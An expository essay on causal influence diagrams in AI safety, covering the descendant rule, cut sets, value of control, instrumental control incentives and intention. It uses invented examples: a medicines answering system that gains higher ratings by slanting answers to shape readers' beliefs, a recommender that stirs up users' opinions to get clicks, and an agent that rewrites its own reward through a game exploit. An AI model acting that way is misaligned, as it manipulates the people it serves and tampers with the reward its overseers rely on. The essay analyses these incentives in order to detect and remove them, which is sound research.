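# Causal influence diagrams, control incentives and the reach of confined AI outputs

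## Influence diagrams and causal models

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent a decision, whatever the decision depends on or affects, and a score that the decision-maker tries to maximise. Its arrows represent causal influence. AI safety researchers draw these graphs for systems that learn by maximising a score. They use the arrows to work out which parts of the world a system could affect, and which of those it could gain by affecting, without needing numbers or examining the system's internals.

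Part of the interest lies in systems with a confined output, which designers restrict to a fixed channel or set of options, such as text that one person reads on a screen. A system that only answers questions can still affect the world because people act on its answers, though it sounds safer than one that moves money or runs code. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within the week. Investors read the prediction and lose confidence, and the company may go bankrupt as a result. It is harder to say whether restricting the channel to text also restricts the consequences, and whether anyone can establish that by looking at a graph. Even stating the problem exactly requires some formal tools.

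### From decision aids to trained systems

Influence diagrams began as an aid for making difficult decisions. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and remember it as an easier alternative to decision trees, which need a separate branch for every sequence of choices and chance events. In *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a reprint of their 1984 chapter, the two decision analysts complain that most people lack the training to understand mathematical descriptions. A computer could process an influence diagram, and a client could also follow it. The method had only a mild impact at first, which *Influence diagrams – historical and personal perspectives* (2005) attributes to a lack of formal foundations, for instance for the independences between variables that a diagram implies.

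Ordinary influence diagrams also carry little information about causes. Whatever is downstream of a decision depends on it causally, but elsewhere in the graph an arrow may record only a correlation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built the theory that separates the two cases, and *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, illustrates it with a lawn. The sprinkler runs half the time. The grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler runs and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Someone who sees healthy grass can therefore infer a 90% chance that the sprinkler is running. If someone lays healthy turf by hand, the chance stays at 50%, because the turf doesn't affect the sprinkler. Turning the sprinkler on, however, gives healthy grass 90% of the time. These figures all rest on the same table of frequencies, but the table doesn't show that the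 arrow runs from sprinkler to grass, and without that direction nobody can predict what an intervention will do.

In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid combined influence diagrams with causal models. His diagrams contained decisions and scores, and people could also use them to ask about the effects of intervening on anything else in the graph.

Before 2019, people mostly used the structure of an influence diagram to save computation. If the graph shows that an observation cannot help, it can be left out, which shortens the search for the best choice. In 2019, Everitt and his co-authors at DeepMind applied the same graphical tests to AI systems, asking what a system trained on a given score would have a reason to observe or control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes this as inverting the perspective. The decision-maker in the diagram is now the system people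 are worried about, rather than the client.

These predictions concern the best possible behaviour, and real systems fall short of it. Everitt and colleagues conceded in 2019 that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defended it as a limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. That defence seems fair for studying what a score rewards, but it is weaker for predicting what a particular half-trained network will do.

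### A question-answering system as a graph

Everitt, Carey and colleagues write in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that a diagram specifies an agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships around it and the limits on its information. The "agent" is whatever makes the decisions, and identifying it in a real system can be a separate problem.

Take a system that answers questions about medicines. A reader asks whether two drugs are safe to take together (Q). The system produces an answer (A). A pharmacists' reference work has an entry on the same question, which serves as the reference key (K). After reading the answer, the reader believes that the combination is safe, or that it isn't (B). She takes both drugs or leaves one in the box (C), and the next morning she is well or unwell (W). In arrows:

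Q → A, Q → K, A → B → C → W

The remaining node is the score S, which the developers compute in one of three ways.

- Scoring by key: they compare the answer with the reference key, so S has arrows from A and K.
- Scoring by rating: the reader rates the answer according to what she now believes, so S has a single arrow, from B.
- Scoring by outcome: they wait until morning and record how she is, so S has a single arrow, from W.

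The rest of the graph is the same under all three rules. Everitt and colleagues drew a similar graph in 2019, with nodes for a query, an answer, the state of the world and a reward for being correct.

A is the decision node, usually drawn as a square. S is a utility node, usually drawn as a diamond or an octagon, and it holds the quantity to maximise. The others are ordinary nodes, also called chance nodes or structure nodes. The arrow from Q to A is an information link, often drawn dotted. It shows that the system can see the question when it answers, though it may ignore it. No link runs from K to A, so the system answers without seeing the key. A link from B to A would be illegal because arrows may not form a cycle, so a follow-up question from the reader would need its own node. Everitt and colleagues (2021) formally define a causal influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph whose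 nodes fall into these three classes, with no arrows out of the utility nodes. They consider only graphs with one decision, which is less restrictive than it looks because a single node can also represent the choice of a whole strategy in a task with many steps.

Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because an arrow only allows for influence, while a missing arrow rules out direct influence. Omitting the arrow from K to B, for example, assumes that the reader never opens the reference work herself. A more complete graph would include an arrow from Q to B, because the reader knows what she asked. It would also include a node for the chemistry behind the entry in the key, with arrows to K and W, because that chemistry affects how she feels in the morning. Neither addition would change the chain from the answer to the outcome, so the smaller graph is sufficient.

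The arrows also determine when one variable can carry information about another. The test for this, called d-separation, considers every path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, given a set of other nodes whose values an observer knows. A known node blocks a path that passes through it as a chain (→ node →) or forks at it (← node →). A collider, where two arrows meet (→ node ←), blocks the path unless the observer knows its value or the value of something downstream of it. If every path is blocked, the two nodes are d-separated, and they are independent given what the observer knows, whatever the probabilities in the model. Under scoring by key, for example, two paths connect the answer A and the key K, one with a fork at the question Q and one with a collider at the score S. An observer who knows only the question learns nothing more about the key from seeing the answer.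 If the observer also knows the score, the path through S opens, so if the system answered "safe" and lost the mark, the key must contain something else. In Carey's smallest case, O → D → U, an observation O affects the score U only through the decision D. Knowing D blocks the path between O and U, so the agent can do as well as possible while ignoring O.

### Policies, interventions and counterfactuals

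A structural causal influence model adds numbers to the graph by giving every node except the decision a function that determines the node's value from its parents' values and a random term of its own. The random terms represent everything the graph leaves out, and they are independent of one another. Formally, the model is a tuple ⟨G, E, F, P⟩, where G is the graph, E the set of random terms, F the set of functions and P the probability distribution over the random terms. Every variable has finitely many possible values. The reader's belief, for instance, becomes $B = f(A, \varepsilon_B)$, where $\varepsilon_B$ might cover how tired she is and what her sister told her about the drugs last year.

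The decision has no function because the agent supplies it. This function is a policy, π, which maps the agent's observations to a decision and includes a random term in case the agent randomises. Once a policy is in place, every node has a function and the expected score $E_\pi[U]$ has a definite value, where U is the sum of all utility nodes (here just S). A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score. A model can have several optimal policies, and they may behave quite differently in ways that do not affect the score.

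An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions unchanged. The arrows into X no longer have any effect, but the arrows out of it work as before. Under do(A = "safe"), every reader gets the answer "safe", whatever she asked. The potential response $X_d$ is the value a variable X takes when an intervention sets the decision D to d. For example, $B_a$ is what this particular reader would believe after reading the answer a, with background factors such as her tiredness and her sister unchanged. The subscript notation comes from the statistician Donald Rubin's potential-outcome framework, by way of Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001).

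As Everitt and colleagues recount, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter objected in 1995 that the meaning of an intervention is sometimes unclear (what would it be to intervene on a person's sex?), and proposed representing each possible intervention by an explicit decision. One could raise the same objection to do(B = b), since there is no way to set a belief directly. The model assumes that the reader's act depends on what she believes and not on how she came to believe it, which may well be false of real readers.

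Often the interesting quantity is the part of an effect that travels along one route. Pearl showed how to define it without holding the variables on the other routes fixed, and the tool is a nested counterfactual, $U_{X_d}$. This is the score that would result if the decision stayed as the policy has it, while X took the value it would have had under the decision d. The computation has two steps. With the random terms at some setting ε, first find the value x that X takes under do(D = d). Then go back to the original decision, set X to x, and compute the score:

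$U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U_x(\varepsilon)$, where $x = X_d(\varepsilon)$

The 2021 paper's example is a recommender system that shows a user either political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the number of clicks. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the definition. Political posts stir the user up, and apolitical posts leave her calm. An apolitical post gets 1 click from a calm user and 2 from a stirred-up one, and a political post gets 4 from a stirred-up user. The policy shows apolitical posts, so U is 1. Switching to political posts would bring 4 clicks. The nested counterfactual keeps the apolitical post but gives the user the opinions that the political post would have produced, which results in 2 clicks. The change in opinion alone accounts for 1 of the 3 clicks that the switch would add. Everitt and colleagues build on this quantity to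 define an instrumental control incentive, which picks out variables that an agent has both the means and a reason to influence.

That calculation, however, requires a user who has seen one post but holds the opinions of someone who saw the other, and no such user exists. Carey reports the criticism that "cross-world" quantities like this one rest on assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle, and acknowledges that he cannot always avoid them. Two models of the medicine reader show how serious this problem can be. In the first, half of all readers believe the drugs are safe whatever they read, and the other half never believe it. In the second, half believe what the answer tells them and the other half believe the opposite. If an experimenter showed "safe" to one random group and "unsafe" to another, half of each group would believe the drugs are safe under either model.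 The experiment therefore could not distinguish the two models, even though the answer affects nobody's belief in the first and everyone's in the second.

Dawid had misgivings about deterministic functions from the start, although his "functional influence diagram" of 2002 is the direct ancestor of the structural causal influence model. He argued that such functions force the modeller to specify relationships she may know nothing about, and that an arbitrary choice among them can change the answer to a counterfactual question. Dawid (2014) still favours an approach without potential responses or deterministic functions, and finds it more straightforward both philosophically and mathematically.

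The objection is strong against a figure such as the 1 click above, because a different choice of functions, equally consistent with every experiment, could give a different figure. It is much weaker against a conclusion that holds for every set of functions compatible with the graph, since that conclusion doesn't depend on which of them the modeller chooses. One example is a proof that an answer cannot affect some variable at all, which depends only on the arrows.

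## Which variables an output can affect

A decision can affect only its descendants, the nodes reachable from it by a directed path. If no directed path runs from a decision D to a variable X, then X takes the same value whatever the agent chooses ($X_d = X$ for every option d). *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rule with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance and, through it, test results. It has no effect on how many students are ill or how many graduate students are in the class, although both also affect attendance.

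In the medicines example, the answer A has directed paths to the reader's belief B, what she takes (C), how she is in the morning (W) and, under all three scoring rules, the score S. A has no directed path to the question Q or the reference key K, so the system cannot alter either.

### Proving the rule

Take any model that fits the graph and any policy, and fix the random terms at some setting ε. Because the graph has no cycles, one can list its nodes so that each comes after its parents. Now go down the list, looking only at nodes that D has no path to. Such a node X cannot have D or a descendant of D as a parent, because D would then have a path to X. All of X's parents are therefore earlier nodes that D has no path to, and the argument has already shown that do(D = d) leaves their values unchanged. (If X has no parents, there is nothing to check.) The intervention replaces only D's own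 function, so X keeps its function $f_X$ and its random term $\varepsilon_X$. The same function with the same inputs gives the same value:

$X_d(\varepsilon) = f_X(\mathrm{pa}_X, \varepsilon_X) = X(\varepsilon)$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_X$ stands for the values of X's parents. Everitt and colleagues rely on a more general version, which they also prove by induction over the variables, following Galles and Pearl (1997).

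The proof doesn't depend on the score or on how good the policy is, so the rule holds for a half-trained system as well as a highly capable one. Predictions about incentives, by contrast, assume perfect rationality. The rule also holds for every setting of the random terms, and so for each individual reader, not just on average. An output can still correlate with a variable it can't affect. A competent system's answers will usually agree with the key because both depend on the question, but nothing the system writes changes the key.

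### What a path leaves open

If there is a path from D to X, then D affects X in some models with that graph, but not necessarily in all of them. In one such model, D is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the node before it, and every other node is 0, so X always equals D. In his thesis, Carey uses this construction to prove that his criterion for instrumental control incentives is complete. It also means that the graph alone can't rule out an effect where there is a path.

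In a particular model, the answer may still have no effect on C. Its influence can stop partway along a route, for instance if it moves the reader from fairly sure to very sure that the drugs are safe, but she would have taken both anyway. Two routes to C can also cancel out. Suppose the answer "unsafe" makes her put one drug back in the box, but also makes her phone her doctor, who tells her to take it after all. She then takes the same drugs as she would have without the answer.

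Carey cites a 1995 result by Christopher Meek that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models with a given graph, which suggests that exact cancellation is unlikely. If an experimenter sets the decision at random, any dependence between the decision and X must come from an effect, so a path from the decision to X produces an effect in almost all models. Galles and Pearl go further and rule out exact cancellation by assumption. As *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) restates their condition, an irrelevance is stable if it persists under every possible probability distribution over the model. When all irrelevances are stable, six axioms about intercepted paths characterise them completely.

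That assumption looks doubtful for deployed systems, because people don't choose the numbers at random. The doctor on the phone, for example, is there to cancel out bad answers. "Almost all" also includes models where the effect is minute, and the graph doesn't show how strong the effect is. So a missing path can support a claim of safety by itself, but if there is a path, someone still needs to look at the details.

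### Affecting a variable and steering it

Heckerman and Shachter define a similar relation without a graph in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*. They call a variable responsive to a decision if, in at least one possible state of the world, two options would give it different values. The state of the world corresponds to ε. One of their examples is a bet on a fair coin, tossed by someone who doesn't know the bet. The chance of winning is one half with either bet, but winning is still responsive to the bet because, however the coin lands, the other bet would have had the other result.

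Heckerman and Shachter write that a responsive variable is "to some degree" under the decision maker's control. That degree can be small, as in the coin example, where the bettor affects whether she wins but can't make winning more likely. If she could see the coin before betting, she would win every time. The graph would gain only an arrow from the coin to the bet, and the bet's descendants would stay the same.

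It helps to write the differences down:

- The decision affects X if $X_d(\varepsilon) \neq X_{d'}(\varepsilon)$ for some setting ε and some pair of options d and d′.
- It can steer X to a chosen value x if there is a single option d for which $X_d(\varepsilon) = x$ at every setting, or at least at most of them.
- Steering X in response to what the agent observes requires a policy that picks different options in different contexts, and hence an information link carrying something relevant.

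Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of readers believe whatever the answer tells them, 20% believe the drugs are safe regardless, and 20% believe they are unsafe regardless. The answer affects only the first group's beliefs. By always answering "safe", the system can get 80% of all readers to believe the drugs are safe, but no answer convinces everyone. The system also can't choose different beliefs for readers with weak kidneys and other readers if both groups type the same question, because its policy gives them the same answer, or the same odds of each answer. Removing an observation can therefore greatly weaken a system's control without removing any descendants.

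In the coin example, an ordinary influence diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning, because the probability of winning is the same for both bets. Anyone who applied the descendant rule to that diagram would wrongly conclude that the bet cannot affect winning. Heckerman and Shachter deal with this by defining a canonical form, in which every responsive variable must be a descendant of some decision. A causal influence diagram must include the arrow from the bet to winning, because the arrows into an ordinary node come from the variables that its function depends on. A trial that only compared average results would not reveal this dependence.

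With the arrows drawn that way, every responsive variable is a descendant of the decision, but a descendant may not be responsive, as in the example of the reader and her doctor. Responsiveness also depends on which states the decision maker considers possible and which options she has, so it can change while the graph stays the same.

### Restricting the options

Suppose the developers replace free text with a menu of two answers, "safe" and "unsafe". If the arrows in the diagram stay the same, the output has the same descendants. It could still affect every one of them, because the copying construction needs only two options. The effect is certain to vanish only when a single option is left, because the system then has no choice to make.

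A restriction shortens the list of descendants only if it cuts an arrow. One can erase the arrow from A to a node X if, for any fixed values of X's other parents and its random term, $f_X$ gives the same value for all the remaining answers. Heckerman and Shachter give a medical example in which a physician can pay a patient to take a treatment. A small payment affects the cure only by getting the patient to take the treatment, but the patient might also spend a large payment on better health care, which could cure them too. A cap on payments removes only this second route.

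Free text is like the large payment. It could contain the phone number of someone selling a third drug, and the reader might call it. A two-item menu removes that possibility, but the path A → B → C → W remains because it requires only a choice between "safe" and "unsafe".

### Cut sets

A cut set between D and X is a set of nodes Z, containing neither D nor X, such that every directed path from D to X passes through at least one node in Z. Holding every node in Z fixed prevents the decision from affecting X. This is because the intervention do(Z = z) disables the arrows into Z, which breaks every directed path from D to X, and the descendant rule then applies to the remaining graph. A theorem in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance* (2013) states the contrapositive: if one variable still matters to another with Z fixed, some directed path between them avoids Z.

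In fact nobody has to hold Z fixed, as long as the decision happens not to change it. If two options give Z the same value at some setting of the random terms, they give X the same value too:

$Z_d(\varepsilon) = Z_{d'}(\varepsilon) \;\Rightarrow\; X_d(\varepsilon) = X_{d'}(\varepsilon)$

Heckerman and Shachter call this being unresponsive in states limited by Z. In their example, a physician recommends for or against a treatment, the patient takes it or doesn't, and the patient is then cured or not. Each of the two recommendations could lead to any of four outcomes, so there are 4² = 16 conceivable kinds of patient. Four of these would make the same choice about the treatment after either recommendation but be cured after only one. Heckerman and Shachter treat those four as impossible, which amounts to assuming that whether the patient takes the treatment is a cut set between the recommendation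 and the cure.

In the medicines example, A → B → C → W is the only path from the answer to the outcome, so {B} and {C} are each cut sets. This is true under all three scoring rules because no arrows leave S.

C is the easier of the two to hold fixed. If the pharmacy hands over only one of the drugs, the reader can't take both, so the answer can't affect how she feels in the morning. That also means a correct "safe" can't help her. If a pharmacist reads the answer before deciding what to dispense, C isn't fixed, because the answer can affect the reader through the pharmacist's decision.

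The cut also fails if a path bypasses it. Suppose a reader who believes the combination is dangerous lies awake worrying and feels ill the next day, regardless of what she took. This adds an arrow from B to W that bypasses C, so {C} is no longer a cut set. {B} is still a cut set, but nobody can set a belief directly.

### Merged variables and missing time steps

These results depend on what the modeller counts as one variable. If she merges B and C into a single node R for the reader's response, the path becomes A → R → W and the only cut set is {R}. The pharmacy can still intervene between belief and action, but the graph no longer shows that point. If she merges the key with the reader's belief into a node for what people think about the drugs, that node is a descendant of A, and the guarantee about the key is lost. These mistakes err on the side of caution, because a merged node that keeps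 all the arrows of its parts preserves every path. Leaving a node out is riskier. If she deletes B and forgets to draw a new arrow from A to C, the graph will wrongly imply that the answer cannot affect the reader's health.

Sometimes people leave out a weak arrow on purpose. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) gives a condition for doing so with three yes-or-no variables, X → Y → Z, and a further direct arrow from X to Z. Let M be the size of the largest direct contribution that X makes to Z while Y stays fixed. On the paper's measure, the simpler graph without the direct arrow has an accuracy of at least

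$1 - \dfrac{2M}{-\log p(z^1)}$

where $p(z^1)$ is the probability of the target event. With natural logarithms, M = 0.1 and an event that happens 1% of the time, the bound is about 0.96. The rarer the event, the larger the direct contribution one can ignore at the same accuracy, which is uncomfortable if the event is a disaster. And once a modeller has dropped an arrow because it is weak, a missing path in her graph is no longer proof that there is no effect.

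Using one variable for a quantity that changes over time is a mistake that is harder to spot. Heckerman and Shachter use the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be bad. The number of eggs in the omelette before he decides and the number afterwards are different variables. He can observe only the first before deciding, and his decision affects only the second. Everitt and colleagues likewise give their recommender system separate nodes for a user's original opinions and her influenced ones. With a single node for opinions, a system that both observed and changed them would create a cycle, which the definition forbids. A modeller could remove the cycle by deleting the arrow from posts to opinions, but the descendant rule would then wrongly imply that posts don't affect opinions.

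The key in the medicines example has the same weakness. The system cannot change the entry that developers use to mark today's answer. But readers may post its answers online, and the editors of the reference work could come across them while preparing the next edition. Next year's key would then be a descendant of this year's answers, and if the developers still used the key for scoring, this year's answers could affect next year's marks. A diagram with a single node for the key cannot show this.

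## Which variables an agent would want to control

A system can affect many things that make no difference to its score. If a system answers a question about two drugs and is scored against an answer key, its answer may change what the reader takes and how she feels in the morning, but these effects don't change the score. To predict what a trained system will do, we need to know which of its possible effects would raise its score.

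In 2019 Everitt and colleagues proposed a test for whether an agent would want to control a variable. An agent has what they called an intervention incentive on a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly, in addition to making its usual decision. A year later Carey and colleagues objected that this test includes too many variables. It implies, for example, that a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even in positions where none of its moves could cause this. A resignation would win the game, but if no move can produce one, it has no bearing on which move the program should choose.

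The two groups combined their work in 2021. They kept the 2019 concept under an older name, value of control, and added a narrower concept that accounts for what the agent can do.

### Value of control

Decision analysts have used the term since the 1980s for what a decision-maker could gain by setting a variable herself. A variable X has positive value of control if

$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}]$

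where g is a new function for X. The new function has the same inputs as the old one (X's parents and its random term), so the agent can fix X at a constant or change how X depends on its parents. It can also change its policy to take advantage.

The first step in finding these variables on a graph is to remove the information links that cannot help the agent. Such a link, from an observation O to the decision D, is called "nonrequisite". A link is nonrequisite if O is d-separated from every utility node downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations. The graph admits value of control on X exactly when a directed path from X to a utility node remains after these links are removed. Here "admits" means that at least one model that fits the graph has the property.

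In the 2019 paper's fitness tracker example, a system recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. It sees the user's step count and an estimate of walking distance that depends only on the step count. Physical activity has value of control because it directly affects fitness. The tracker's firmware also has value of control, because better firmware would make the step count more accurate and so improve the recommendation. The distance estimate has no value of control. Its only path to the score runs through its link to the decision, and that link is removed because the estimate adds nothing to the step count.

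Everitt and colleagues prove in 2021 that the criterion is both sound and complete. For soundness, suppose that no path from X to a utility node remains, and let g be any new function for X. Some optimal policy for the modified model ignores the useless observations, because they carry no further information about any score the agent can influence. Call it $\tilde{\pi}$. Under this policy, X has no route to the score, so the new function makes no difference:

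$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}[U_{g}] = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}[U] \leq \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$

The agent could therefore do just as well without controlling X.

To show completeness, suppose a path remains. If it avoids the decision D, let X be 0, let each later node on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Changing X to 1 then raises the score by 1. If the path runs through D, X can affect the score by controlling what the agent sees. For example, suppose a hidden coin H is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the agent observes X·H, and the score is H·D. While X is 0, the agent sees only 0, and its expected score is 0 whatever it does. If X becomes 1, the agent sees the coin, matches it and scores 1 every time.

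Value of control is too broad for predicting behaviour, but it remains useful for deciding what to protect. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019 that if a diagram is literally correct, an agent can do nothing about a variable that isn't downstream of its decision, but diagrams are often only approximations. In their example, the right sequence of moves in Super Mario can make the game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to rewrite its own reward, and few designers would have included that path in the diagram. If a variable has value of control but the diagram shows no path to it from the decision, a missing arrow would matter a great deal.

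### Adding what the agent can do

An instrumental control incentive exists on X if the decision affects the score by way of X. The definition uses the nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$ from the first section, in which only X responds to the alternative decision d. In Carey and colleagues' version, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a possible set of observations $\mathrm{pa}_D$ and an alternative decision d such that

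$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain control incentives by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through a variable X, and the other influences it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change the score, the agent has an incentive to control X.

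The graphical criterion is a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X, or ends at it:

D → … → X → … → U

To prove soundness, suppose there is no such path. Then either D has no path to X, or X has no path to any utility node, because otherwise the two paths would join to form one. If D has no path to X, the descendant rule gives $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$, so replacing X by $X_d$ changes nothing. If X has no path to any utility node, then $U_x(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for every value x, including the value X would take under d. In both cases $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ at every setting of the random terms, so the two expectations are equal.

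To prove completeness, suppose the graph has such a path, and take the copying model from the previous section, in which D is 0 or 1 and every later node on the path copies its value. The total score then equals D, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and scores 1. If X is replaced by the value it would take under d = 0, X and the nodes after it become 0, and the score falls to 0. This model therefore has an instrumental control incentive on X. Carey extends the theorem to sets of variables, where the path needs to pass through only one member of the set.

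The two criteria differ only for variables that are not downstream of the decision D. If X is downstream of D, a path from X to the score can't go back through D, because that would create a cycle. Useless information links therefore make no difference, and the graph admits both properties on X or neither. In the chess example, no path runs from the program's next move to an earlier resignation, so there is no instrumental control incentive on that resignation. The incentive is possible for a resignation after the opponent has seen the move, because that resignation is downstream of the move.

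Because the definition requires the inequality for *every* optimal policy, a model can have no instrumental control incentive on a variable even when some optimal policies work by controlling it. Suppose a reader gives full marks to any polite answer, and also to any answer that reassures her, however rude. A polite answer gets full marks whatever she believes, so one optimal policy doesn't depend on her belief, and the model therefore has no instrumental control incentive on it. Yet a rude answer that falsely reassures her is also optimal if it always works, and a system might well learn to give it. The graphical result is stronger because the soundness proof holds for any policy. If there is no path through the reader's belief, no policy can gain by changing it.

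### The medicines system under a rating

When answers are scored by rating, the path is A → B → S, so the graph admits an incentive to control the reader's belief. As an invented example of a model with this incentive, suppose the system can give a plain answer, which mentions that the evidence is thin, or a slanted one, which leaves this out. The plain answer gets a good rating with probability 0.5 and the slanted one with probability 0.6. A good rating scores 1 and a bad one 0.

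The optimal policy gives the slanted answer, and its expected score is 0.6. Now keep the slanted answer but give each reader the belief she would have had after the plain one:

$\mathbb{E}[S] = 0.6, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S_{B_{\text{plain}}}] = 0.5$

Replacing only the belief lowers the expected score by 0.1, so the incentive exists.

The second figure is a cross-world quantity, but here an experiment can measure it. The answer affects the rating only through the reader's belief, so a reader who holds the belief the plain answer would produce gives the same rating as one who received that answer. Developers can estimate both figures by assigning answers at random. This works whenever X lies on every path from the decision to the score.

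Suppose the developers now hire a fact-checker, who deducts 0.2 from the score of every slanted answer. This adds an arrow from A to S. A slanted answer now scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average, so the optimal policy switches to plain answers and scores 0.5. But a plain answer combined with the belief that a slanted one would have produced would score 0.6, because there would be no deduction. Since 0.6 ≠ 0.5, the incentive on belief remains even though the system now gives plain answers. If the fact-checker stopped making deductions, slanted answers would be optimal again.

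An instrumental control incentive on belief does not always indicate manipulation. If readers disliked slanted answers and gave plain ones a good rating 70% of the time, the optimal policy would be to answer plainly. There would still be an incentive on belief, because the belief produced by a slanted answer would lower the expected score from 0.7 to 0.6. A good teacher is in much the same position when students grade her on what they have learned. The incentive means that the score depends on how the system changes the reader's belief, and someone still has to judge whether that change is good.

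The graph also can't show whether a particular model has the incentive. If both answers got good ratings half the time, swapping one belief for the other would leave the expected score at 0.5, and the system would have no instrumental control incentive. Belief would still have value of control, because a system that could set beliefs freely might get a good rating from everyone.

### The three scoring rules compared

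The answer A has directed paths to B, C, W and S under all three rules. The rules differ in which of these variables have a path onwards to the score. Leaving out A itself, the graph from the first section admits the following:

| Scoring rule | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| By key | Q, K, S | S |
| By rating | B, S | B, S |
| By outcome | B, C, W, S | B, C, W, S |

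Suppose that, under scoring by key, the system's answers agree with the reference key on 80% of questions. If the system could write the key, it could make every entry "safe", answer "safe" every time and get full marks, so the key has value of control. But no answer changes the key, so $K_a = K$ and $S_{K_a} = S$ for any answer a, and there is no instrumental control incentive on the key. The question Q also has value of control, because the system would do better if it could choose easy questions. But it receives the question before it answers, so there is no instrumental control incentive on Q either.

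This result holds only for the entry used to mark today's answer. If answers leak into later editions of the key that developers also use for scoring, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on those editions. The value of control on K is a reason to check for such leaks.

Q is absent from the second and third rows because the graph is simplified. Without an arrow from Q to B, the question can affect the rating only through the answer, and the link from Q to A is useless. The system could get the best possible rating without reading the question, which is absurd, since real readers know what they asked. Adding the arrow Q → B makes the question useful and gives it value of control under both rules. The smaller graph is enough to find what the answer can affect, but not what the system would gain by controlling. The added arrow doesn't change the list of instrumental control incentives,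 because Q is still upstream of the answer.

Scoring by outcome gives the longest list of variables the system would want to control, but it isn't obviously the worst rule, because only it rewards the system for the reader being well. However, the system can gain by influencing what she takes. If she is more likely to be well the next morning after skipping one drug, the system may gain by answering "unsafe" even when she needs both, because the harm from a missed dose may take a month to appear. Scoring by key gives the system no reason to influence anything in the reader's life, though its answers may still affect her.

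### A content recommender

Everitt and colleagues' main example of an instrumental control incentive is a system that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. It chooses them using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts and her original opinions together shape her later, influenced opinions. Her clicks depend on the posts and on these influenced opinions.

Every variable in this graph apart from the decision has value of control, including the user's original opinions and the system's model of them. But the posts come too late to change the original opinions or the model. Only the clicks and the influenced opinions are on a path from the posts to the score, so only they admit an instrumental control incentive. The system is meant to seek clicks, but its incentive to influence opinions worries its designers. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for instance, that an emotional user's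 clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. They propose a different scoring rule to remove the incentive to influence opinions.

The argument holds only if the arrow from influenced opinions to clicks is causal, which data on users' behaviour may not settle. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of the same situation, one with an arrow from a variable X to the score and one without. Both give the same joint probabilities under every policy, and both meet Heckerman and Shachter's weaker standard for a causal diagram, but only the one with the arrow shows the incentive. A company could have complete records of posts, opinions and clicks and still draw the wrong diagram if it had varied only the posts. To tell which diagram was right, it would need to know what users would click on if their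 opinions changed for some other reason.

Even with the right arrows, the graph shows only whether an incentive exists. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help to compare the strength of incentives. A recommender that gains one click in a million by changing opinions can have the same diagram as one that gets half its clicks that way.

### Incentive and intention

An incentive depends on the scoring rule and the world, but whether a system *intended* an effect depends on why it acted, and therefore on what it believed. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal definition of intention in 2018, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revised it for structural causal influence models.

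In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. This idea of intention is narrower than some legal ones, which include side effects that the person knew were almost certain.

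In symbols, suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂ instead. It intends to influence a set of variables Y if guaranteeing π's effects on Y would make π̂ at least as good:

$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi}}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$

The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would satisfy the inequality. Otherwise one could add any side effect to the set and call it intended. Sets are necessary because an agent can have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money if she could get only one of the three. She intends all three, but not receiving the charity's newsletter, which comes with the donation.

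In the rating example, the system gives the slanted answer and scores 0.6. If readers were going to form the same beliefs anyway, a plain answer would also score 0.6. The system therefore intends to influence their beliefs, provided its model of the situation matches the diagram.

Ward and colleagues refine this by asking in which settings of the random terms the agent intends an outcome. Suppose half of all readers give a good rating after either answer, 10% do so only after the slanted one, and 40% never do. If the 10% were guaranteed to hold the beliefs the slanted answer gives them, the plain answer would also score 0.6, so the system intends to influence only those readers. The slant may change other readers' beliefs too, but the system doesn't choose it for that reason.

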